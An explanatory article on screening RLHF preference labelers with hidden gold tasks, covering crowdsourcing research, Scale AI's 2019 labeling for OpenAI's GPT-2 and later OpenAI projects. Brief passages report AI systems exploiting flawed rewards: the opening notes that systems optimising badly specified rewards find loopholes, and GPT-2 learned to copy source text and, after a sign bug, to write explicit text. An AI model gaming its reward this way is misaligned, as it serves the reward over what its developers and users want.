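# Screening preference labelers with benchmark tasks without excluding honest disagreement

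## Why preference labels need screening and have no full answer key

Developers of AI language models pay people, called labelers, to compare the models' outputs, and they train the models on the resulting choices. In each preference comparison, a labeler reads two or more outputs and picks the best one. Some labelers guess, some cheat and some lack the necessary skill, so companies screen them. Companies often do this with benchmark tasks, also known as gold or golden questions, which have stored answers and are hidden among the real tasks. A benchmark gate is the rule that admits or removes a labeler according to their score on those tasks. A gate needs right answers, but many preference comparisons have a right answer only in part.

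### From a comparison to a model's behaviour

Preference labels are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to score higher. Developers moved away from this because success is hard to define formally in many tasks, and a system that optimises a badly specified reward tends to find loopholes in it (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can often pick the better of two answers, which is easier than writing an excellent one.

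For example, a labeler must choose between two chatbot responses to a parent's request to explain to an eight-year-old, in under 80 words, why the sky is blue. Output A is accurate, but it is 150 words long and uses "wavelength" and "molecule" without explaining them. Output B is 60 words long, warm and easy to follow, but it includes a passing claim that sunlight takes eight seconds to reach the Earth, when it takes about eight minutes.

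Many such clicks train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an output and returns a number $r$. In the usual formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two numbers gives the predicted probability that a labeler picks A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices. The language model then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher-scoring outputs. Labelers don't check most of these outputs, so any problems in the labels carry over to them unnoticed.

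Developers have reason to screen labelers because careless labels make the reward model less accurate. If 90% of careful readers prefer A to B, the fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.2. If people who click at random replace a fifth of those readers, A's share drops to 82% and the gap to about 1.5, so the reward model learns a weaker preference for A. A labeler who always picks the longer output does more harm than one who clicks at random, because those errors all favor longer outputs.

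Screening can distort the same number. Suppose that seven readers in ten prefer A and three prefer B for considered reasons, which gives a gap of about 0.85. If screening removes two of those three, the split becomes seven to one and the gap rises to about 1.95, which makes a contested question look nearly settled.

### Three kinds of labeler, one click

A malicious labeler acts in bad faith, by guessing for pay, automating the work or trying to steer the data. An under-qualified labeler tries but lacks the language skills, knowledge or understanding of the instructions that the task requires. A dissenting labeler is competent and sincere but has preferences that differ from the majority's or the developer's.

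Suppose the developer uses the sky comparison as a benchmark task and stores A as the correct answer, judging that a false statement is worse than a broken word limit. A malicious labeler who always clicks the right-hand option picks B. An under-qualified labeler reads both outputs carefully but doesn't know how long sunlight takes, and picks B because it is shorter and kinder. A dissenting labeler notices the error but still picks B, reasoning that the child will forget the figure, whereas A ignores the parent's limit and loses the child in the first sentence. All three labelers have the same recorded answer. Removing the dissenting labeler would be a wrongful exclusion, and keeping either of the others would be a wrongful admission. The developer also learns little from one correct answer, because a labeler who guesses at random picks A half the time.

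Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, looked at how real workers divide. They put a 34-question survey on CrowdFlower, a platform that distributed small paid jobs to a large online workforce, and paid 1,000 people 20 cents each. They also used two attention checks, items that test only whether the person read them. At least one of the two tripped 432 people. Of the 568 who passed both, only 335 gave flawless responses to the rest of the survey. Five experts then read what the other 665 had written and sorted them into five types, with very high agreement among themselves:

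- Ineligible workers did not meet the stated conditions. Some wrote that this was their first task, in a survey open only to people who had completed five.
- Fast deceivers typed gibberish or pasted the same text into every box.
- Smart deceivers respected the form of a question and ignored its substance, for instance by entering "one, two, three" as keywords for the tasks they liked.
- Rule breakers gave partial answers, such as fewer keywords than the five that the question demanded.
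- "Gold standard preys" followed the instructions, gave valid responses, and failed a check anyway.

Nearly 60% of the people who failed a check were fast deceivers, so the checks caught a lot of bad faith. They also missed a lot, since more than 20% of the people who passed but gave imperfect responses were smart deceivers. The gold standard preys came to just over 6%. If that is a share of the 665 people whom the experts sorted, there were about 40 of them, or about one in eleven of those who failed a check. As a group they took longer over the survey than any other type that failed, which suggests they were not rushing to get paid. Gadiraju and colleagues attributed their failures to lapses of attention and advised survey designers to identify these people afterwards and use their answers.

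The five types map only roughly onto malicious, under-qualified and dissenting labelers. Both types of deceiver look malicious. Ineligible workers and rule breakers could be under-qualified or careless. A strict screen would wrongly exclude the gold standard preys, who are sincere, but they failed because of a slip rather than dissent and might have passed on another day.

Dissenters do not appear in the typology because the study scored people only on open-ended questions where experts could call a response acceptable or unacceptable, and deliberately left out subjective responses. Its "maliciousness" score is the share of a person's answers that the experts rejected, so somebody who honestly misread every question would get the maximum. Gadiraju and colleagues state that a response does not reveal the intention behind it.

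### What a stored answer can test

Choosing A or B combines several judgements. Some are matters of fact, such as whether the labeler read both outputs to the end, noticed that A breaks the word limit, and caught the false figure in B. A developer can write down an answer to each of these in advance and defend it to anyone. Other judgements have no such answer, including whether B's warmth is charming or cloying, whether 150 words is too long for a curious child, and whether a small falsehood is a worse fault than a missed instruction.

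Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, use a scale from earlier work on content analysis. It starts with manifest content, which anyone can observe, such as a word count. Disagreement there means that somebody made a mistake. Next is latent pattern content, such as what an unclear photograph depicts, which guidelines can define well but people can still reasonably disagree about. Last is latent projective content, where people have to draw on their own background and beliefs, as when they decide whether a remark is sexist. Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement about manifest content as noise to remove and disagreement about the other two kinds as signal to keep. They classify whole tasks this way, but a preference comparison is hard to classify because it can involve all three kinds of content at once, and the labeler gives only one answer.

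The answer format also affects how much labelers agree. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowd workers which of two web documents was more relevant to a search query. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.498 when workers had to choose one document. When they could also call the two equivalent, they did so in 39% of judgements, and agreement fell to 0.253. Hui and Berberich suspect that the extra option may itself explain the drop. Another reading is that people agree more readily on which item is better than on whether the difference is big enough to count. If so, testing labelers on items with a stored answer of "equal" is risky.

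A developer can make more comparisons checkable by setting rules. If the instructions state that a false statement always outweighs a fault of length, the sky comparison has a right answer, and a labeler who picks B has broken a rule. This is reasonable when the developer wants labelers to apply its own policy, but it makes less sense when the developer wants to know what people like. Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary case from the University of California, Los Angeles, where researchers classifying television programmes by violence pursued agreement between coders so single-mindedly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, auniform result that few viewers would have agreed with.

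### Where hidden test questions come from

Benchmark tasks descend from the "gold standards" of language-processing research, sets of human-labelled examples used to train and test software. Crowdsourcing platforms used similar examples, called gold questions, to test workers. Gadiraju and colleagues draw on a 2011 paper by Oleson and colleagues, who generated gold questions by program and used them to give workers feedback as well as to test them. By 2015 gold questions were the typical remedy for poor work. Hui and Berberich report that a worker on CrowdFlower first took a quiz made of test questions and then met more of them scattered through the paid work. The platform could ban anyone whose accuracy fell below a threshold, by default 0.7. Hui and Berberich applied this method to preference judgements, and took their answer key from trained judges at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations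 for search engines. The data-labelling company Scale AI used hidden benchmark tasks in 2019 when it collected preference comparisons for OpenAI.

### The case for keeping disagreement

Anyone who uses an answer key assumes that each item has one correct answer. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, call this the first of seven myths about human labelling; the second is that disagreement is bad. Their evidence comes from a task in which people read a medical sentence with two highlighted terms and chose the relation it expressed between them. Everyone chose "treats" when a sentence stated outright that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus. Answers split between "treats", "prevents" and others when another sentence reported that wartime doctors, short of antibiotics, had used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The split was informative because the second sentence is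 vague about what antibiotics do to typhus.

Disagreement can also come from overlapping categories. People, including experts, could not reliably separate "cause" from "side effect". Aroyo and Welty also accept that disagreement sometimes comes from a worker doing a bad job. A mismatch with the majority may therefore be evidence about the item, the answer options or the person, but a benchmark gate counts every mismatch against the person.

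Expert knowledge can also lead a labeler to a "wrong" answer. One of the sentences says only that a physician identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked it as stating a cause because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease, while lay workers read it literally and marked no relation. A gate that stored the literal reading as the correct answer would have failed the experts.

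Aroyo and Welty also object to the usual ways of handling disagreement. They found that ever more detailed guidelines eliminated disagreement but did not improve quality, because the guidelines forced people into choices they may not have thought valid. In common practice, more than 90% of examples get only one labeler each, which hides disagreement altogether. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the spread of answers settled only at about 15 people per sentence. A follow-up, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), adds majority voting to the practices that hide disagreement. More recently, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and argue that the idea of a single "ground truth" leads the field to treat human disagreement as technical noise.

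Labelers still need screening. Kraus and Kroll reject the proposal to keep every label, because people get tired and misread instructions in subjective tasks as well. Aroyo and Welty set aside the least clear sentences, then measure how far each worker's answers depart from everyone else's. They label a worker low quality if that worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and generally agrees with no other individual worker. They report that this identifies low-quality workers with more than 90% effectiveness. The method spares a minority whose members answer alike, but it offers much less protection to a person whose taste nobody else in the sample shares. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found that similar filters often remove people who disagree instead of spammers. The medical examples also apply only partly to preference labels, because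 they concern what a sentence means, whereas two labelers can fully understand both answers about the sky and still want different things from them.

### What a benchmark gate has to achieve

A good gate would rarely admit bad labelers or exclude good ones, cost little, catch bad labelers early, and use items that labelers cannot recognise as tests, but these goals conflict.

The most obvious conflict is between the two kinds of error, since a higher pass mark excludes more guessers but also more honest people who made a mistake or disagreed with the expected answer. The size of this tradeoff depends on the number of items and how often honest people miss them, because both affect the probability of passing.

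Screening quickly worsens the conflict, because a verdict based on a handful of items depends largely on luck. There is still a strong case for it. In the survey by Gadiraju and colleagues, 233 of the 432 people who failed a check had already given an unacceptable answer to the first open-ended question. But so had 81 of the 568 who passed, and a company that dismissed people for that one answer would have lost them too.

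Catching bad labelers quickly also costs money. Hui and Berberich put one test question on each page with eight real pairs, so a ninth of the judgements they paid for gave them no new information about the documents. More test questions per page would expose a bad labeler sooner but raise that share. Labelers can also memorise a small stock of test questions and pass the answers on, so a company has to keep paying competent people to write new ones. Statistical models that score labelers by comparing them with one another don't need an answer key, but they bring back the problem of the labeler whose judgements resemble nobody else's.

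The hardest conflict is between keeping test items secret and being fair to dissenters. The sky comparison could be made fairer by giving the two outputs the same length, tone and vocabulary, so that they differ only in whether sunlight takes eight minutes or eight seconds to reach Earth. A dissenting labeler would then have no reason to pick the false one. But two outputs that differ in only one detail look like a test, and a smart deceiver would slow down for that item and then go back to clicking at random. Giving the outputs different lengths and tones, as real outputs have, would disguise the test but would again give the dissenter a reason to pick the "wrong" one.

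## How Scale AI screened labelers for OpenAI in 2019

In 2019 OpenAI hired Scale AI to supply labelers for training GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences. OpenAI described the project that September in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, which was franker about what went wrong than the account Scale AI published on 12 November.

The project had four tasks. In two of them, labelers read a book excerpt and picked either the most positive and happy continuation or the most vividly descriptive one, depending on the task. In the other two, they picked the best summary of either a news article or a Reddit post from the TL;DR data set. Labelers always chose one of four outputs, so a random guess had a 25% chance of matching any given answer.

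### No time for a second opinion

OpenAI wanted to collect labels online, meaning while the model was training. Labelers judged GPT-2's latest outputs, and their choices changed the model before it wrote more, so slow labels would have stalled training. Scale AI had to return each label in under 30 minutes and deliver about 5,000 an hour.

On most projects, Scale sent each task through several people, who worked in parallel or checked one another, and graded each person against the finished version. It also held batches back while it gathered evidence about the labelers, and had people redo the doubtful tasks. Both practices took longer than the half hour available, so Scale sent each label to OpenAI as soon as one person had done the task, and nobody reviewed it. The exception was an apparently random 5% of comparisons that five labelers answered, which let OpenAI measure agreement later.

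The time limit turned out to be necessary for only half of the tasks. For the two continuation tasks, labels collected in advance on the untrained model's outputs worked about as well as labels collected online. Online collection helped with summaries, where labelers preferred the model trained on online labels to one trained on the same number of advance labels nearly two-thirds of the time. OpenAI's researchers had expected online collection to be crucial for every task, so they had Scale gather even the advance labels under the same time limit.

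OpenAI also changed the question labelers answered because it needed to grade them. An earlier version asked them to rate outputs from 1 to 10, which can give more information than a single choice. But if one careful labeler gave three outputs 4, 6 and 8, and another gave them 7, 8 and 9, they would agree on the order, yet a gate that compared raw scores would count them as disagreeing unless somebody first rescaled each person's numbers. If most scores were 7s and 8s, a lazy labeler could also pass by always answering 7. Scores also drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing outputs. OpenAI replaced the ratings with a choice among four outputs, so the gate only had to check whether the labeler had picked the stored option.

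### Mining benchmark tasks from agreement

Scale AI already used benchmark tasks on other projects, where its in-house quality team usually made them by hand. According to Scale, that would not work here because OpenAI wanted to start new experiments without waiting for Scale's staff, and the tasks were so ambiguous that staff had trouble finding comparisons whose answer was certain. Scale built a system to find such comparisons automatically.

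Scale started with a small group of its most trusted labelers. They learned each task from OpenAI's written instructions, and OpenAI's researchers also supplied about 50 comparisons that they had labelled themselves. Several trusted labelers then answered the same sample of comparisons between outputs that GPT-2 had written before any preference training. If almost all of them picked the same output, the comparison became a benchmark task with that output as its stored answer. Scale didn't use comparisons as tests if the labelers were split. It let its wider pool of freelancers into the project only once it had enough benchmark tasks.

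Scale mixed unmarked benchmark tasks in with the freelancers' real ones. Software kept a running estimate of how well each freelancer did, and Scale removed those who did badly. At first every freelancer got benchmark tasks at the same fixed rate, but this took too long to reveal changes in performance, and Scale had noticed that even its best freelancers were inconsistent from day to day. It therefore began to vary the rate, giving a freelancer more benchmark tasks as soon as it suspected their work was getting worse. The rate also depended on the system's confidence that the freelancer could handle a particular category of task.

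Giving a labeler a burst of tests lets Scale judge them sooner and lets a good labeler who slipped once recover. It also adds paid answers that don't train the reward model, on top of the data the project threw away from poor labelers. In a short training run, this extra work could easily exceed the labels OpenAI used, so the published figure of 5,000 labels for a continuation task understates how much labeling people did. In longer runs there was only modest extra work, and Scale could use the reliable labelers it had identified again on other tasks.

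Scale's staff also checked the screening by auditing labelers close to the pass mark, looking for both wrongful exclusions and wrongful admissions. These audits could catch bad luck, since one or two answers can change the result near the mark, but they were less suited to finding systematic mistakes. A sincere labeler whose taste consistently differs from the trusted group's could score far below the mark, and a labeler with a good shortcut could score far above it. An audit of borderline cases would miss both. Neither company gives the pass mark, the number of people removed or the number of decisions the audits reversed, so outsiders can't calculate a rate of wrongful exclusion.

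Scale also had checks that did not depend on the benchmark tasks. Alerts went off when labelers' agreement with one another, their speed or their average time per task moved outside the expected range. Every day, labelers redid a small sample that OpenAI's researchers had labeled, and an alert went off if the quality was too low. Scale also tested changes on "synthetic projects", copies of finished projects with a similar workforce, so that bad changes would not affect paying customers.

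### Tests that were clearer than the work

Scale AI acknowledged that choosing benchmark tasks by consensus made the benchmark unrepresentative of the real work, because people are more likely to agree on clear comparisons than on ambiguous ones. It accepted this because it wanted to remove malicious and under-qualified labelers while leaving room for human preference and subjectivity.

This is a good argument when it comes to malicious labelers who guess. If one continuation in a sentiment comparison has a character hugging her brother and the other three have somebody bleeding, anyone who has read the instructions will pick the hug, even a person with unusual tastes. Somebody clicking at random will miss it three times in four. Comparisons that split the trusted labelers have no stored answer, so labelers can choose as they like without risk. A screen built from typical comparisons would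 have been much harsher, since OpenAI's own researchers picked different outputs nearly four times in ten.

The argument is weaker for under-qualified labelers. Someone with weak English can pick out a hug from a set of injuries and still be unable to compare four continuations that differ only in irony or slightly in mood. Scale was aware of the general problem and mentioned item response theory, the part of test design that relates a question's difficulty to what can be learned about the person answering it.

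Its later advice to customers went in the other direction. Scale AI's *Production Workflow* recommends that evaluation tasks, its newer name for benchmark tasks, be diverse and generally harder than the training exercises that labelers do first. According to Scale AI's *Rapid Quality*, accuracy on evaluation tasks usually centres on 70–80% in a healthy project. If it centres on about 90% and audits of the real work show lower accuracy, the customer may need harder tasks. One example in the documentation is finding licence plates in photographs taken at night, where a missed plate is plainly a mistake. If a quarter of labelers "miss" a preference comparison, however, they may just disagree with the stored answer. In 2019 Scale could have tested skill better with harder comparisons, but it would have failed more dissenting labelers.

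Scale's reasoning also assumes that any competent person would choose the answers the trusted labelers agree on. That group was small, Scale had picked its members for their accuracy, and they had all learned the task from the same instructions. A few people can agree by chance on a question that divides everyone else. If the trusted labelers shared a taste or habit, it could get into the stored answers, and other labelers would then have to match it to pass the gate.

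### Picking the longest option

A related weakness appeared in the descriptiveness task, where labelers were told to judge both the quantity and the vividness of physical details, such as how a scene looks, sounds or smells. During this project, Scale AI saw quality dip in an audit, and the average time people spent on each task had started to fall.

Staff found that the most descriptive of the four continuations was very often the longest. The differences in length were small, because OpenAI cut every continuation off at a full stop between its 16th and 24th token (a token is a word or a piece of one). But a labeler could still click the longest option without reading any of them, stay within the gate's tolerance and earn far more than an honest labeler.

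The screening could not catch labelers who simply picked the longest option, because that option usually matched the stored answer. Scale noticed the habit only because it was also running audits and timing people. It then added benchmark tasks in which the longest option was wrong, and gave them extra weight. The companies published no figures, but as a hypothetical example, if the pass mark is 80% and the longest option is correct on 90% of benchmark tasks, a labeler who always picks it passes. If Scale adds counter-examples until the longest option is correct for only half of the score, the same labeler gets 50% and fails. A labeler who reads the options honestly should still do well, provided that the counter-examples are as clear as the other benchmark tasks.

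This repair works only for shortcuts that staff already know about, and it doesn't fix labels that people have already sent. Most of those labels would have been correct, because longer text was usually more descriptive. The errors would have fallen on the exceptions, which are the comparisons a reward model needs in order to learn that description and length are different.

### Recognisable tests and late removals

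Scale AI described its benchmark tasks as indistinguishable from real ones, but OpenAI's researchers found that this was true only at the start of a training run, because the benchmark outputs all came from the untrained GPT-2 while the real outputs came from a model that kept changing. In one published example from the sentiment task, three people walk up to the counter in a police station. The untrained model continues with lines like "Hello, can I help you?", whereas the trained model has the constable smile and his eyes twinkle. A labeler who had spent a few hours reading continuations like the trained model's might well suspect a test when all four in a task were flat.

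The summaries changed even more during training. OpenAI found that 96% of the sentences in the untrained model's summaries of Reddit posts did not appear in the post, compared with 29% for the trained model. OpenAI doesn't report that anybody exploited the difference. But even with honest labelers, the screening still measured how well people judged a kind of output that the model had largely stopped writing. Scale's later documentation advises customers to refresh evaluation tasks every week so that labelers don't learn to spot them, but a weekly refresh would have helped little in a training run that lasted a few days.

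The companies also disagree about what happened to bad labels. Scale AI wrote that benchmark tasks let it guarantee that it never returned work from labelers who fell below the quality threshold. OpenAI's researchers wrote that some of a poor labeler's labels might already have gone into the reward model by the time the system identified that person. Both statements can be true if Scale meant the labeler's score at the moment of delivery, but that would make the guarantee much weaker. A labeler who starts guessing keeps a good score until they have missed enough benchmark tasks to lower it. At the full rate of 5,000 labels an hour, all the labels needed for a continuation task could arrive in about an hour, possibly before the system had detected a problem.

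OpenAI often discovered only after a training run had finished that data quality had fallen. Deleting the bad labels at that point would not have undone their effect, because GPT-2 had already changed in response to them and later labelers had judged the changed model's outputs.

Labelers had no way to report that a training run was going wrong. A coding error once reversed the reward, and the model learned to produce sexually explicit text, which the instructions had told labelers to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training was over. They concluded that any labeler should be able to stop a run that is going wrong, just as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to halt the production line.

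### Copied summaries

The most serious failure was that labelers preferred copied text. After training on 60,000 comparisons, GPT-2 had mostly learned to copy, taking 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries directly from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. When the trained model was compared with a program that just copies the first three sentences of the text, labelers preferred the program's summaries 55% of the time for Reddit posts and 60% of the time for news.

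OpenAI's researchers disagreed with the labelers and thought the human-written summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. They suspected that labelers were following a rule of thumb, "if the summary copies, then select it", because checking for copying is much faster than judging a summary.

The labelers' preference for copied summaries is partly defensible. They were instructed to reject summaries that contained information missing from the source, and the instructions did not forbid copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, only 6 of the untrained model's were accurate for Reddit posts and 6 for news, compared with 26 and 29 of the trained model's. A labeler who picked the copied summary out of four, most of them inaccurate, would therefore be following the instructions. But as OpenAI points out, this does not explain why labelers also preferred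 copies to accurate summaries written by people.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes OpenAI's next summarisation project, which trained and supervised its labelers much more closely. Those labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and when the researchers checked the ratings themselves, they generally agreed. On Reddit posts, simple copying did badly. The 2019 labelers may therefore have been right to prefer copying for news, where reporters tend to put the main facts first, but were probably taking a shortcut on Reddit posts. If OpenAI had treated copying as an error in both tasks and screened labelers on that basis, it might have excluded people for a judgement about news that its own researchers later shared.

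The screening test was unlikely to catch freelancers who took the shortcut of looking for copied text. It compared them with trusted labelers, who had worked from the same instructions, on outputs from the untrained model. That model seldom copied, but its copied summaries were accurate, so the trusted labelers probably often agreed on the copied summary. If so, a freelancer who always looked for copied text would have scored well. Scale's daily comparison with the researchers' own labels was more likely to reveal the difference in standards between labelers and researchers, but neither company has said what it showed.

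### How often labelers and researchers agreed

OpenAI later measured agreement on two of the four tasks. For each task, two researchers labeled 100 comparisons that five labelers had already answered, all between outputs of the untrained model. The table gives the percentage of cases in which two people picked the same output out of four.

| Who is compared | Sentiment | Reddit summaries (TL;DR) |
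|---|---|---|
| Two random guesses | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The researchers knew what they wanted and had every reason to label carefully, yet they disagreed with each other on almost two comparisons in five. Some of the labelers' disagreement must therefore come from the tasks rather than from carelessness. But the labelers agreed much less than the researchers did, even after screening had removed the people who failed.

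A simple model helps to show what kind of gap this is. Suppose that a share $s$ of labels comes from people who choose as the researchers do, and that the rest are random guesses. On sentiment, a researcher and a labeler would then agree with probability

$$0.25 + s\,(0.62 - 0.25)$$

To match the measured 44%, $s$ has to be about 0.51. Two labelers would agree beyond chance only when both were careful, which happens with probability $s^2$, so their expected agreement is $0.25 + 0.51^2 \times 0.37$, or about 35%. That is close to the measured 38%. Random guessing could explain most of the sentiment results, although other explanations would fit too.

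The model can't account for the summaries. The same calculation gives $s \approx 0.36$ for them and predicts that two labelers agree 30% of the time, but they agreed 46% of the time. The sample was small, but even if the true agreement between researchers and labelers were 48%, two margins of error above the measured value, the model would predict only 40% agreement between labelers. The labelers must have shared some standard that the researchers didn't have. It could have been a shortcut, a real preference or a different reading of the instructions, and agreement rates alone can't show which.

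The researchers' technical paper reports these figures inconsistently. Its main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement between researchers and labelers, but its table gives them as the rates between pairs of labelers. The table is probably more reliable, since it lists all the rates side by side with their margins of error. If the main text were correct, the researchers would have agreed with the labelers more often on summaries than on sentiment, which would remove the basis for thinking the labelers had a separate standard.

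### Changes after the project

OpenAI concluded that poor data quality had been the limiting factor and that online collection had made it worse. It planned to collect labels in large batches instead, so that it had time to check each batch before training on it, and Stiennon and colleagues report that it had done so by 2020. OpenAI also suggested asking labelers to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction, rather than choose the better of two summaries. Two labelers may disagree about which of two flawed summaries is better because they weigh the flaws differently. If they describe problems instead, they may name different ones and still accept that the other person has found a real one. A company could then check their answers without requiring them to have the same priorities.

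Scale extended its automatic benchmark system to all of its language and categorisation work and to part of its work on images. By June 2025 OpenAI was winding down its use of Scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Scale now reviews every label, which it could not do in 2019. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that check each label against the project's rules, with human experts for difficult cases. Other agents look for text that a language model probably wrote and for behaviour that suggests low effort. Scale reports that the AI laboratories it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass, but a customer can accept data without knowing whose preferences are missing from it. Reviewing every label may also increase the risk to dissenting labelers, because a reviewer can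 mark them down on comparisons where people reasonably differ. In 2019 Scale scored them only on comparisons where the trusted labelers had nearly all agreed.

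## How later preference datasets chose their labelers

In 2019, Scale AI tested freelancers by comparing their answers with the consensus of a small trusted group. Developers who collected preference data later mostly compared labelers' answers with the developers' own. A low score on such a test can result from poor effort, poor skill or different taste, and some published procedures distinguish these causes much better than others.

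### Teaching labelers the researchers' taste

Stiennon and colleagues said openly that in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project they wanted summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment. They hired labelers because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves. A labeler who understood a Reddit post perfectly but preferred a different kind of summary was therefore making mistakes by the researchers' standard.

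The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers, discussed the disagreements, and drafted instructions for a larger group, which they recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge. New labelers were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who met the minimum speed and rate of agreement with the researchers stayed on.

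Labelers needed the feedback because the written instructions gave no rule for the hardest part, which was trading one quality of a good summary off against another. The instructions only listed six qualities in rough order of importance, with "essence" first and accuracy third. Labelers were to learn the trade-offs "through practice and feedback on our website".

One published comparison shows how hard it can be to say which of two summaries is better. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and is having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both problems but claims that she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she doesn't say outright. The other accurately reports her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose the first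 summary and three chose the second. If researchers tell new labelers which choice is better in cases like this, the labelers' later agreement rate partly measures how well they learned the researchers' priorities.

Other parts of the procedure encouraged labelers to make an effort, whichever summary they preferred. Before seeing the original post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. The researchers used these notes to find ambiguous wording, but such notes also show whether a labeler has read the summaries. OpenAI paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, so these labelers had less to gain from a shortcut than the 2019 freelancers who clicked on the longest text.

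Most comparisons went to only one labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the shared questions to compare labelers with one another and show them where they disagreed, but considered the resulting statistics a crude measure of quality. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, discussed disagreements in video calls, and dismissed the lowest performers.

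On comparisons between two summaries, where chance agreement is 50%, labelers agreed with researchers 77% (±2) of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4). These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, when labelers chose among four options. But in 2019 labelers agreed with researchers far less often than researchers agreed with each other, and by 2020 that gap had disappeared.

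It may seem odd that labelers could match the researchers better than the researchers matched each other. The margins are wide enough for chance to explain it, but it could also happen for a simple reason. Suppose that each researcher makes the team's usual choice with probability $q$ and departs from it independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

To match the measured 73%, $q$ has to be about 0.84. A labeler who always made the team's usual choice would therefore match any one researcher 84% of the time, more often than a second researcher would. But that labeler would still be marked wrong on about one comparison in six if the answer key came from a single researcher.

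When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of their earlier disagreements were probably oversights that a colleague could point out, but others may have been reasonable differences that one of them gave up for the sake of a common standard.

### Why dropping weaker labelers did not help

Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing some of the labels, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Labelers had recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. For each labeler, the researchers estimated the confidence level at which a choice would match the researchers' own 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful than the rest, but removing them still made the reward model worse. Leaving out the labelers with lower agreement rates did not help either.

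This may be because even the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers on 65% of the hardest comparisons. At that rate, 650 of a labeler's 1,000 labels would match the researchers' choices and 350 would not. The 350 errors cancel as many good labels, but a margin of 300 remains, and deleting the labeler's work loses it. Random clicking produces no such margin on average.

This is good evidence against removing people merely for being below average, but it doesn't show much about whether a project needs screening at all. Anyone who guessed would probably have failed the paid training, and the researchers dismissed the lowest performers during the project, so the comparison was mostly between good labelers and slightly less good ones. Stiennon and colleagues also report the result in one sentence, without figures, so it's unclear how many labelers they left out or how much data they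 lost by doing so.

The finding doesn't show that the researchers benefited from dissent, either. They chose between reward models using a validation set of only the more confident labels, which they expected to match their own choices. If they judged the filtering the same way, a label was useful when it helped predict what they would want. A dissenting labeler's answers could be useful by that measure because most were conventional, even if the unusual ones only added noise.

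The researchers found one way to improve labels without excluding anybody. When they had three labelers judge the same comparison and used the majority answer, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. This keeps labelers who disagree with the majority but still overrides their answers. It also costs three times as much, and the researchers usually preferred to spend the money on more comparisons.

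### Screening for sensitivity at OpenAI

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that was better at doing what users asked. The work covered a much wider range of requests than summarisation, and some of them were controversial. OpenAI wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and chose them by four criteria:

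- Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, and the researchers measured how often these marks agreed with their own. "Sensitive" meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political text.
- Candidates ranked several outputs for the same request by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own answers.
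- Candidates wrote responses to a few sensitive requests that called for nuance, and the researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
- Candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two criteria and a score of 6 on the third. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively, but without seeing the candidates' names.

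The writing test measures a skill, with some room for the marker's taste. The two agreement tests are harder to interpret, because whether a political remark provokes strong feelings depends on the reader. OpenAI included the fourth criterion because it wanted a team that could recognise sensitive content in many areas, but it could not legally hire people by demographic group. A candidate with unusual knowledge of what offends a particular community could do well on that criterion but lose marks on the first for flagging things the researchers had missed.

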